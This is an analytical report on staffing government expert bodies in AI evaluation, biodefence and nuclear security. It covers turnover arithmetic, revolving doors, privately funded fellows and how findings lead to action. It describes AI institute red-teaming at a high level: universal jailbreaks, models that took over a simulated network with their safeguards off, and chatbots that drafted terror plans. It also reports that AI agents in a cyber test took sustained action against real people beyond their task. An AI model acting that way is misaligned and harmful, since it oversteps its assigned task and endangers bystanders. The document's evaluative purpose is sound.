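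More recent figures are less clear. The share of recent graduates in public-health-related jobs is 97% in CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2023 Annual Update* and about 90% in the latest update. CDC may have changed the measure, but graduates also have fewer government jobs to take. A union counted 95 new hires at CDC between January and July 2026, or about one for every six people the agency had laid off or put on leave (The Pulse of NH's *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026)).

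In a 2023 survey, CDC also asked graduates about their careers one, three and five years after the programme. Of those who answered the question, 87% reported a promotion or more responsibility in the past year or two, according to CDC's *What's Next?* There was no comparison group, and many doctors and scientists of the same age could probably say the same. About a fifth of the 200 people CDC contacted did not reply, and they may have been doing less well.

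Other countries have copied the programme. *Thirty years of an advanced field epidemiology training programme* evaluates the German version, and *Building Global Epidemiology and Response Capacity with Field Epidemiology Training Programs* gives a rough estimate for many of the others. The results below use different definitions of staying, so they can't show which programme keeps the most people.

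| Programme | People counted | Result | How measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1970–88 classes | 234 | 71% still in epidemiology | survey with a 90% response rate |
| US, 1991–96 classes | 430 | 13% went first to a state or local health department | review of first jobs |
| US, foreign officers, 2009–17 classes | 78 | 83% went first to CDC | personnel records and exit surveys |
| US, recent graduates | — | about 90% in public-health-related jobs | CDC's figure, February 2026 |
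| Germany, 1996–2025 | 91 | 70% in German public health services | survey |
| Programmes in other countries | — | about 80% with the health ministry or its equivalent | estimate |

### Alumni in senior posts

Winquist and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles*, matched the programme's alumni with lists of people who had held five kinds of public health post, mostly between 2000 and 2016. Alumni held 185 of the 353 jobs (52%). They included 29 of the 50 directors of CDC's centres and 61 of the 175 state epidemiologists.

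The 52% depends partly on which posts the study chose. Seventy of the alumni were career field officers, who help health departments prepare for emergencies. Alumni held 90% of these jobs, which are less senior than most of the others. Without these jobs, the alumni share falls to about 42%.

The 185 people in the study are less than 5% of the about 4,000 the programme had trained by 2022, so the study does not show that half of all graduates become leaders. It also did not count graduates who led university departments, city health agencies or charities.

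### Would they have stayed anyway?

None of these figures measures how many people the programme kept in public health. People apply because they are already interested in the field, and CDC chooses about one applicant in seven. About 34 of the 47 officers in the class of 2025 already had a master's degree in public health. Most of them would probably have made a career in the field without the programme.

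Suppose 80% of a class of 47 would have stayed in public health without the programme, and 90% actually stay. The programme then keeps about five extra people, rather than the 42 that the retention rate seems to imply. It may also make the other 37 or so better at their work, which a retention rate can't measure.

The same problem affects the comparison between field and headquarters training. The programme matches officers with host teams, so people who wanted to work for a state may have sought a state placement. CDC sent 26 officers of the class of 2025 to health departments and similar partners, up from 16 the year before. Even if placement caused the whole difference that Moolenaar and Thacker found, that shift would lead only about two more people to take a first job with a state or local department.

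CDC could get much better evidence from its application records, which it has kept electronically since the class of 2009. It could compare the careers of people it narrowly accepted with those of people it narrowly rejected. The two groups should have had similar interests and abilities, so most of the difference in their later careers would come from the programme. AI and nuclear fellowships could do the same, but they have only a few dozen fellows a year and would need to combine several years' results.

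Training can also move talent between places without adding much to the total. CDC originally admitted foreign officers partly to build up epidemiology in their home countries, but most then stayed in the United States. Temate-Tiagueu and colleagues suggest that training people in their own countries is a better way to build up epidemiology there. In 2021 CDC began letting its overseas offices nominate candidates, who had to agree to work at the nominating office for at least two years after their training.

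### How many recruits short stays require

An organisation that wants to keep its size has to replace everyone who leaves:

**recruits needed each year = number of posts ÷ average stay in years**

With 200 posts, about as many as the UK institute has, two-year stays require 100 recruits a year and four-year stays require 50.

People also spend part of their stay learning the job and part of it handing over to a successor. Suppose learning takes the equivalent of six months and handover takes two. These times are invented, and a wait for security clearance would make the first of them longer. The useful work is then:

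**useful work = posts × (stay − learning − handover) ÷ stay**

| Average stay | Recruits a year | Share of time in full work | Full-time work from 200 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 200 | 33% | 67 people |
| 2 years | 100 | 67% | 133 people |
| 4 years | 50 | 83% | 167 people |
| 7 years | 29 | 90% | 181 people |

An employer with two-year stays therefore pays 200 people for the work of 133. If each post is also empty for three months between occupants, the employer gets the work of 119 people, compared with 157 for four-year stays. The calculation leaves out the time staff spend teaching. With two-year stays, 50 of the 200 staff would be learning at any time, and nobody teaching them would have been there longer than two years.

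Extending stays from four years to seven adds much less than extending them from two to four. An employer with little to spend on retention should therefore start with people who are about to leave after two years.

Short stays also make a pause in recruitment much more damaging. Each new class of the Epidemic Intelligence Service replaces the one that is leaving, so the federal hiring freeze in 2025 threatened to halve the programme. A team with four-year stays would lose only a quarter of its people in a year without recruits. The health department exempted the Service in time, according to CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program*.

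### What could make up for the lost time

Supporters of short service argue that it attracts better people, and the pay gap alone makes this plausible. A researcher who gives up $1.8 million a year to work in government loses $3.6 million over two years and $36 million over a twenty-year career, so she is far more likely to accept a two-year post. In the example above, people who stay two years would have to be 25% more productive than people who stay four to make up for the extra time spent learning and handing over. That seems possible for a few exceptional researchers but unlikely for 200 people.

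Short service also spreads knowledge. With two-year stays, 100 people leave each year instead of 50, and some of them will use what they learned at a nonprofit, a university or another agency. In the formula for the net effect of a hire, this benefit is A, the change in what someone achieves later.

Two-year stays produce 33 fewer person-years of work each year than four-year stays, but 50 more leavers. Government service needs to add only two-thirds of a person-year, or eight months' work, to what each leaver achieves over the rest of their career to make up for the lost work. This assumes that people learn as much of lasting value in two years as in four. If they learn less, each leaver would have to gain more.

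Eight extra months of work over a career seems realistic for a young evaluator who has tested unreleased models and seen how ministers use the results. It seems less realistic for an experienced researcher who already knew how to run such tests, and for her A may even be negative.

### Institutional memory

In the arithmetic, a new person is a full replacement once they have learned the job, but some knowledge leaves with their predecessor. A report can record the result of a test but not why the team rejected three other designs. If everyone stays for exactly two years and start dates are spread evenly, the average staff member has been there for one year, and nobody was there for a decision made three years ago.

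The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects countries' compliance with the treaty banning chemical weapons, has struggled with this problem. Its professional staff can normally serve at most seven years, and one OPCW job advertisement offers a two-year first contract with six months' probation. The limit keeps the OPCW a "non-career organisation", as it calls itself, and regular departures make room for recruits from more of its member states.

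Staff who stay seven years spend little of that time in training, but the seven-year limit forces out people who are hard to replace. Few people have handled chemical munitions, and their number is probably falling now that countries have destroyed their declared stockpiles. In 2023 member states let the director-general keep up to 10 staff for up to three extra years.

A March 2025 decision went further by allowing the OPCW's director-general to open some posts to former staff, normally after a break of at least three years (OPCW, 2025). No more than 20 people rehired this way may serve at any time. Each can return only once, for up to seven more years, with no extension. The executive council asked for annual reports on how the change affects performance and how well the organisation preserves knowledge, and it will review the policy in 2027.

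These exceptions suggest that handover notes alone had not solved the problem. Most of the limit remains, so member states evidently still value the turnover. It will be hard to tell from the review who would have applied if they could have stayed for a whole career.

DARPA limits the loss of institutional memory through contractors, who often stay longer than the programme managers they support and know how earlier programmes worked. But this gives private firms more influence over new managers, who may depend on the contractors for advice in their first months.

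The importance of institutional memory also depends on the work. Arms-control negotiators rely on knowledge of old treaties, and the State Department lost some of that knowledge after it absorbed the independent arms-control agency. Methods for testing AI models go out of date much faster, and someone who has just left an AI company may know more about the newest systems than a colleague who left one five years ago. Two-year stays are therefore easier to justify at an AI institute than at an arms-control bureau, though an institute still needs someone who remembers which promises a company made and whether it kept them.

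Mixing long and short stays can preserve much of this knowledge. If 40 of the 200 posts are held for ten years each and the other 160 for two, the organisation needs 84 recruits a year and gets the work of 144 people. The gain in working time is modest, but there is a larger benefit in having long-stay staff who can teach newcomers, as permanent staff do at the Epidemic Intelligence Service.

### Leaving for the companies under test

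An evaluator on a two-year contract has to think about the next job soon after starting, and the best-paid jobs are at the companies whose models the evaluator tests. Critics worry that evaluators might favour companies they could later join. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, made this kind of move when she joined Anthropic in 2025, soon after leaving government, though that doesn't show that she favoured the company while in office.

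Research on other agencies gives mixed results. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively than their colleagues, perhaps to show how good they were.

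An AI evaluator could respond to either incentive. Finding a serious fault in a famous model improves a researcher's reputation, and companies want to hire people who can do it. Evaluators are probably more tempted to be lenient in decisions that outsiders can't see, such as whether to call a fault serious or how long to give a company to fix it.

The law deals with some of these conflicts. US officials must generally withdraw from matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with. After they leave, they may never represent a new employer before the government on a specific matter they personally worked on, such as a contract. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for at least a year. In Britain, former civil servants may need permission to take outside jobs for up to two years after leaving.

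These rules work badly for a small AI institute because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. An evaluator on a two-year contract who talks to three of them about jobs in the last six months might be unable to test most of the important models during that time. A ban on joining any AI company for a year after leaving would prevent this, but it would also discourage the people short service is meant to attract.

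People also disagree about whether it is a loss when government specialists move to companies. A former government tester may help a company find faults in its models earlier, or help it pass the government's tests without making the models much safer. An institute can reduce that risk by changing its tests often and having someone who isn't job-hunting approve the results.

### Fellows paid by private donors

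Privately funded fellowships raise a conflict of interest at the start of government service as well as at the end. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon was paying fellows to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose main funder was Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and had personal ties to Anthropic's leaders.

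Critics quoted by Politico thought the fellows would shift attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to catastrophic risks from future AI. Some also feared that strict licensing rules, which people in the same network supported, would protect the largest AI companies from competition.

Horizon replied that it does not promote particular policies and that its fellows work for their host offices. Supporters can add that members of Congress choose their own fellows and can ignore them. Politico mainly described connections and shared priorities. An example of a donor telling a fellow what to recommend would be stronger evidence of influence.

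Privately funded fellowships are also much older than the dispute about AI. Scientific societies have paid for AAAS fellows in Congress for half a century, and congressional offices want them because they can afford few scientists themselves. Without outside money, many offices would get their technical advice from lobbyists, who have a much more direct interest in the result.

These replies work better against the charge that donors control individual fellows than against the broader charge that donors influence which subjects Congress works on. A free fellow costs an office almost nothing, so the office may accept one on a subject it would never have paid to cover. A donor who funds only specialists in catastrophic AI risk can therefore shift Congress's time toward that subject, even if every fellow gives honest and independent advice. People who think Congress neglects these risks will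 see this as an improvement, but they should expect donors with other priorities to do the same.

Politico reported in December 2023 that AI companies had also helped to pay for fellows, with Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others funding part of the cost of a group of AAAS fellows working on AI in the Senate. AAAS, a long-established scientific society, selected the fellows, so the companies had less control over them than over their own employees. But a fellow who advises on rules that apply to a company helping to pay for the post has a more obvious conflict of interest than one whose donor sells nothing.

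Paying fellows with public money would remove the donors' influence at a modest cost. If a fellow costs $150,000 a year (an invented figure), 50 fellows would cost $7.5 million a year. Congress would have to agree on which subjects deserve fellows. Until it does, offices could at least publish who their fellows are, who pays them and which bills they work on.

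## From expert staff to reduced risk

Government specialists rarely reduce a risk alone. An evaluator who finds a dangerous fault in an AI model depends on the developer to fix it, and a physicist who finds poorly guarded uranium abroad needs two governments to agree before anyone can move it. Hiring a specialist reduces risk only after a series of steps, and if one step fails, all the work before it can be wasted.

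1. **Access.** The specialist can examine the thing in question, such as an unreleased model, a virus or a missile base.
2. **Tools.** The specialist has the software, laboratory or instruments to test it.
3. **Finding.** The test produces a correct result that the people with power to act didn't already have.
4. **Recipient.** The result reaches one of those people, such as a developer, a minister or a medicines regulator.
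5. **Decision.** That person does something they would not otherwise have done.

The US AI institute completed all five steps in 2025, when OpenAI gave its staff early access to test ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user. They found two security flaws that could let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day of being told.

### What the UK institute found

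AI companies have given the British institute unusually good access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to the New York Times feature in The Star, and released its findings six days after the announcement. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to Beaumont.

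It has found major gaps in every leading model it tested. In spring 2026, its red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The year before, biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions. Davies, who leads the red team, says companies report back on their fixes.

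The companies' documents support him. Transformer points out that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities the institute found. They list none from the American centre, though it may have reported some privately. It is harder to tell how much safer the models became, because a developer can block one technique and leave a similar one open. The number of flaws found doesn't show this either. The institute and the security company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents in one exercise, but many were probably variations on the same few weaknesses.

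### From a test to official advice

On 1 December 2026 the institute published a result that immediately led to official advice. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately built way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design. The models had to gain control of the company's research systems without a password or any hints.

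Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that AISI had planned to use the test for several months, and that its director, de Zoete, said his team had expected it to last much longer.

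The test conditions made the attack easier. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A faulty router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from the internet.

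The NCSC published advice the same day. It told organisations that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date and advised them to disconnect any system that does not need the internet. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the advice was more urgent but not new, and warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards.

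Advice reduces risk only if organisations follow it. A week earlier, an attack had taken many of Britain's online benefit services offline. The Prime Minister believes AI tools enabled the attack, and he has since ordered a review of every department's cyber defences.

### The institute and the Prime Minister

Burnham saw the Zero Energy results before he spoke to MPs on 30 November, when he read parts of the institute's letter to them (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). According to the letter, AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence this is speeding up development. Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked developers to work with the institute on new standards.

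The institute was one of several influences on Burnham. The Prime Minister's Office says he questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of progress that Saturday, the day before the letter's date. Byrne, an MP who took part in the hearing, says many of the principles Burnham set out had appeared in a parliamentary report two weeks earlier. Burnham might have given much the same warning without the institute, though probably with weaker technical evidence.

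His response also shows the limits of the institute's power. He asked companies to be transparent but did not order them to be. The institute can't require a developer to submit a model, delay a release or fix a fault, and its researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models. If a company stopped cooperating, the institute would lose access to that company's models and couldn't take the later steps toward reducing their risks. It also keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't check whether anyone acted on it.

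Testing can also create risks. During one of the institute's cyber evaluations, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had limited the agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed its test design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing. Any estimate of what its staff achieve should subtract harm of this kind.

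### The American centre's part in the 2026 decisions

The US institute also has access and skilled staff. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and in May 2026 it announced that it would also work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials then told it to take the announcement down, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. This made the agreements harder for outsiders to follow, but it does not prove that they ended.

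Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for national security reasons. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before. Its director, Fall, reportedly briefed officials on the model's abilities or was briefed on them, but Transformer found that the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the investor David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to help restore access.

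Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, according to Portfolio's *Kényes pillanatban érte veszteség az Egyesült Államokat* (2026). CAISI had only a small part in this decision too. Its test results may have influenced some officials in private, but there is little public sign of it. Both companies later released their models more widely.

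The government was therefore willing to use its power over companies but made little use of the people it employed to judge their models. In Britain, the institute's evidence reaches the Prime Minister, but he has so far relied on requests to companies.

New arrangements have not made CAISI's place much clearer. An executive order in June asked developers to submit models voluntarily before release and gave agencies 60 days to write a common plan for evaluating them. The administration also announced Gold Eagle, an information centre that finds and ranks cyber vulnerabilities, but did not name CAISI among the agencies involved. CNA reported in October that CAISI does have a role in the testing plan. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a White House office refused to release key documents about the plan, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information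 on AI Testing Framework*. The office had reached an agreement with a nonprofit in September after a lawsuit over the records.

### The halt in published assessments

The Wall Street Journal report says officials including Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the executive order. The centre kept testing models for the government. Some officials suspected that Cairncross wanted more control over testing, but a White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

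The halt was partial. On 17 July CAISI (2026) released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, completed 22 days after the model came out. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released and found that its safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, so a fix by the developer would protect fewer people than a fix to a model that runs only on a company's servers.

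The centre's website still showed that assessment as its latest on 24 November, more than four months later. One piece of public work has appeared through a partner, the company Scale AI. In October Scale published DualChem, a test to help agencies judge the risk from AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

It makes sense to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help an attacker, and a developer needs time to fix a fault before others learn of it. But if a finding is published and officials ignore it, Congress, customers or other researchers may still act on it. The Associated Press reports that Congress began asking about the missing assessments in August.

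### Closer to power

The plan to have the centre's officials report to the White House could strengthen the centre. Its results had little influence on the June decisions, partly because the people who made those decisions worked elsewhere, and an evaluator who reports to the President's advisers is harder to overlook. The UK institute also moved closer to senior decision-makers when it joined the Cabinet Office in 2026, and the Prime Minister has since quoted it to Parliament.

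Critics have some reason to fear that officials will alter or suppress the centre's findings. The White House removed the centre's director over his past job at Anthropic, and the officials who stopped its publications would have more control over its staff if it moved closer. Moving closer would help most if the centre could still publish findings that embarrassed the administration. Burnham chose to publish his institute's letter, but a later prime minister could refuse.

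Congress could protect the centre better by writing its duties into law, as the House bill would. That bill would also order a study of moving the centre out of NIST, and some members have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose job of promoting growth can conflict with warning about the products of the industry it supports. A larger draft bill would have the centre license private auditors of AI companies. Developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

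### Medicines for an attack that may never come

BARDA has helped about 100 products win FDA approval, licensing or clearance since Congress created it in 2006. They include treatments for anthrax, vaccines against smallpox and Ebola, and many diagnostic tests. Companies did most of the laboratory work, but few would have developed an anthrax drug without government money, because the government is almost the only customer.

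An approval is still only an intermediate result. Researchers can't ethically give people anthrax or smallpox, so the regulator may accept evidence from animals that a drug works. It approved tecovirimat for smallpox this way in 2018, and the government bought large stocks. In later trials, the drug did not speed healing in patients with mpox, a related disease. It may still work against smallpox, but nobody can be sure before an outbreak.

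Ebola provides better evidence because outbreaks occur naturally. In a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018–19, about half of the patients who received an older antibody treatment died, compared with about a third of those who received either of two newer ones. US government scientists helped discover one of the newer drugs, and BARDA paid for much of the other's development.

Stockpiles often fail later in the chain from expert staff to reduced risk. The United States once held more than 20 million doses of Jynneos, a vaccine against smallpox and mpox, but most expired and the government did not replace them in usable form. When mpox reached the country in May 2022, the national stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses. More than a million others were in Denmark, many waiting for American regulators to inspect the factory that had filled the vials. The outbreak eventually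 infected more than 30,000 Americans. Government scientists and contract managers had already produced a good vaccine, and hiring more of them would have helped less than making decisions about replacement stock and the inspection sooner.

### Nuclear material removed

Nuclear security has the most measurable results of the three fields. Since the 1990s, NNSA and its predecessors have removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7,000 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium from other countries. More than 30 countries and Taiwan no longer have any highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 could be enough for one bomb, so 7,000 kilograms is enough for roughly 280. The true number could be lower, because some of the uranium was less enriched, or higher, because a bomb needs less plutonium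 than uranium.

A small team can achieve a lot once governments agree. In 1994, 31 Americans spent about six weeks at a factory in Kazakhstan packing almost 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which military aircraft then flew to the United States. The uranium was enough for more than 20 bombs, and the team spent less than four person-years on site. That figure excludes the work of the diplomats, planners, aircrews and Kazakhstan's staff, without whom the team could not have gone.

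American specialists also helped improve security at dozens of Russian nuclear sites until Russia ended most of this cooperation in 2014. The specialists still had the skills, equipment and money, but they had lost access to the sites. Even when nuclear material is successfully removed, there is some doubt about how much risk this prevented, since nobody knows which stocks thieves would have reached.

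### Inspections after New START

New START let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear bases. Inspectors could choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried, which can't be reliably determined from satellite images. The two countries made 328 inspections between 2011 and March 2020. Each team had at most 10 inspectors, so the American side needed no more than 180 inspector trips a year, though many other people analysed the results.

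The inspections stopped because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia refused to allow them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. By the time New START expired in February 2026, American inspectors had not visited a Russian base for almost six years. The expiry ended the legal limits on both arsenals and the right to demand new inspections. No treaty has replaced New START.

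The United States can still count silos, submarines and bombers from space, and its laboratories can still develop inspection methods. A verification specialist's work now mainly helps prepare for a possible future agreement. This preparation could be very valuable if negotiations begin, because new inspectors take years to train, but for now nobody has to act on what the specialist finds.

### What only a state can do

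The best argument for working in government is that a state can obtain secrets, compel companies and sign treaties. The power to sign treaties is the strongest of these reasons. No nonprofit could have counted warheads at a Russian base or flown uranium out of Kazakhstan on military aircraft.

The argument about secrets is more mixed. Only people with clearances can compare a model's answers with classified weapons data, but companies also let private groups such as METR test systems that the public can't see. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit those groups' access or stop using them. They could do the same to the UK institute, though refusing a government would probably do them more harm.

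These two institutes lack the state's power to compel companies. The EU AI Office does have legal powers, but its technical team is much smaller. The argument therefore supports giving evaluators such powers more than it supports the jobs they have now.

Outside groups often have more freedom to publish. In 2021, researchers at American nonprofits used commercial satellite pictures to find fields of new missile silos in China, and published the locations. Intelligence agencies already knew about the silos but had not made them public. Outsiders also have useful ideas that officials have missed. In 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, proposed that the United States buy uranium from Russian warheads and use it as reactor fuel. Only the two governments could make such an agreement, but they might not have done so without Neff's proposal. They agreed to it in 1993, and over the next twenty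 years Russia converted 500 tonnes of the uranium, equivalent to about 20,000 warheads.

Private money can also complete a government project. In 2002 the Nuclear Threat Initiative promised $5 million to help clean up a research reactor site near Belgrade, because the US government lacked the authority to pay for the clean-up. Serbia would cooperate only if the site was cleaned up, so the promise made it possible to remove 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

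The claim that outsiders work faster is weaker for AI. The UK institute published results on Mythos within a week, and CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 in about three weeks. CAISI's problem in 2026 was getting permission to publish.

Some government work doesn't require secret information or depend on the White House. In spring 2026, GAO, which works for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without the developers' knowledge, using products that anyone can buy. All four helped plan a terrorist attack. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that each plan took less than 12 hours and that outside experts judged the attacks workable. GAO published its conclusions but did not say which model produced which plan, so customers can't use the report to choose a safer one.

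### What this implies for G

G, the risk reduction a person achieves in a government post, depends on every step of the chain. Judging by the rough figures below, output per person is a poor measure of G.

| Result | Staff and time behind it |
|---|---|
| Over 30 AI models tested by the UK institute | about 110 person-years of technical work by the end of 2025, if the team grew steadily; this includes all its other research |
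| About 100 products approved with BARDA's help | fewer than 1,000 government staff over some 18 years, plus companies' scientists |
| Almost 600 kg of uranium removed from Kazakhstan | 31 people on site for about six weeks |
| About 160 American inspections under New START | at most 10 inspectors each, over nine years |

Testing a model and removing a bomb's worth of uranium can't be measured in the same unit, and the figures leave out people whose work was essential. They also can't show what would have happened otherwise. If METR would have found the same fault three months later, the government tester's contribution is to have provided protection three months earlier. A smallpox vaccine can be worth its cost even if it is never used, as insurance can, so G has to include emergencies that might have happened.

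The earlier invented example shows how much the last steps matter. The researcher who left a nonprofit had a G of 6, her old employer lost 4 units, and her later work added 1, for a net gain of 3. Suppose G is 6 because her findings would reduce risk by 15 units if people acted on all of them, and people act on 40%. If half of that action depends on publication and her agency stops publishing, G falls to 3 and the net gain falls to zero, even though her skill and effort haven't changed.

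Hiring a second researcher like her would leave the net effect at zero. Together they would achieve 6 units in government and their later work would gain 2, but two nonprofits would lose 8. Letting the first researcher publish again would restore the gain of 3 without taking anyone else from a nonprofit.
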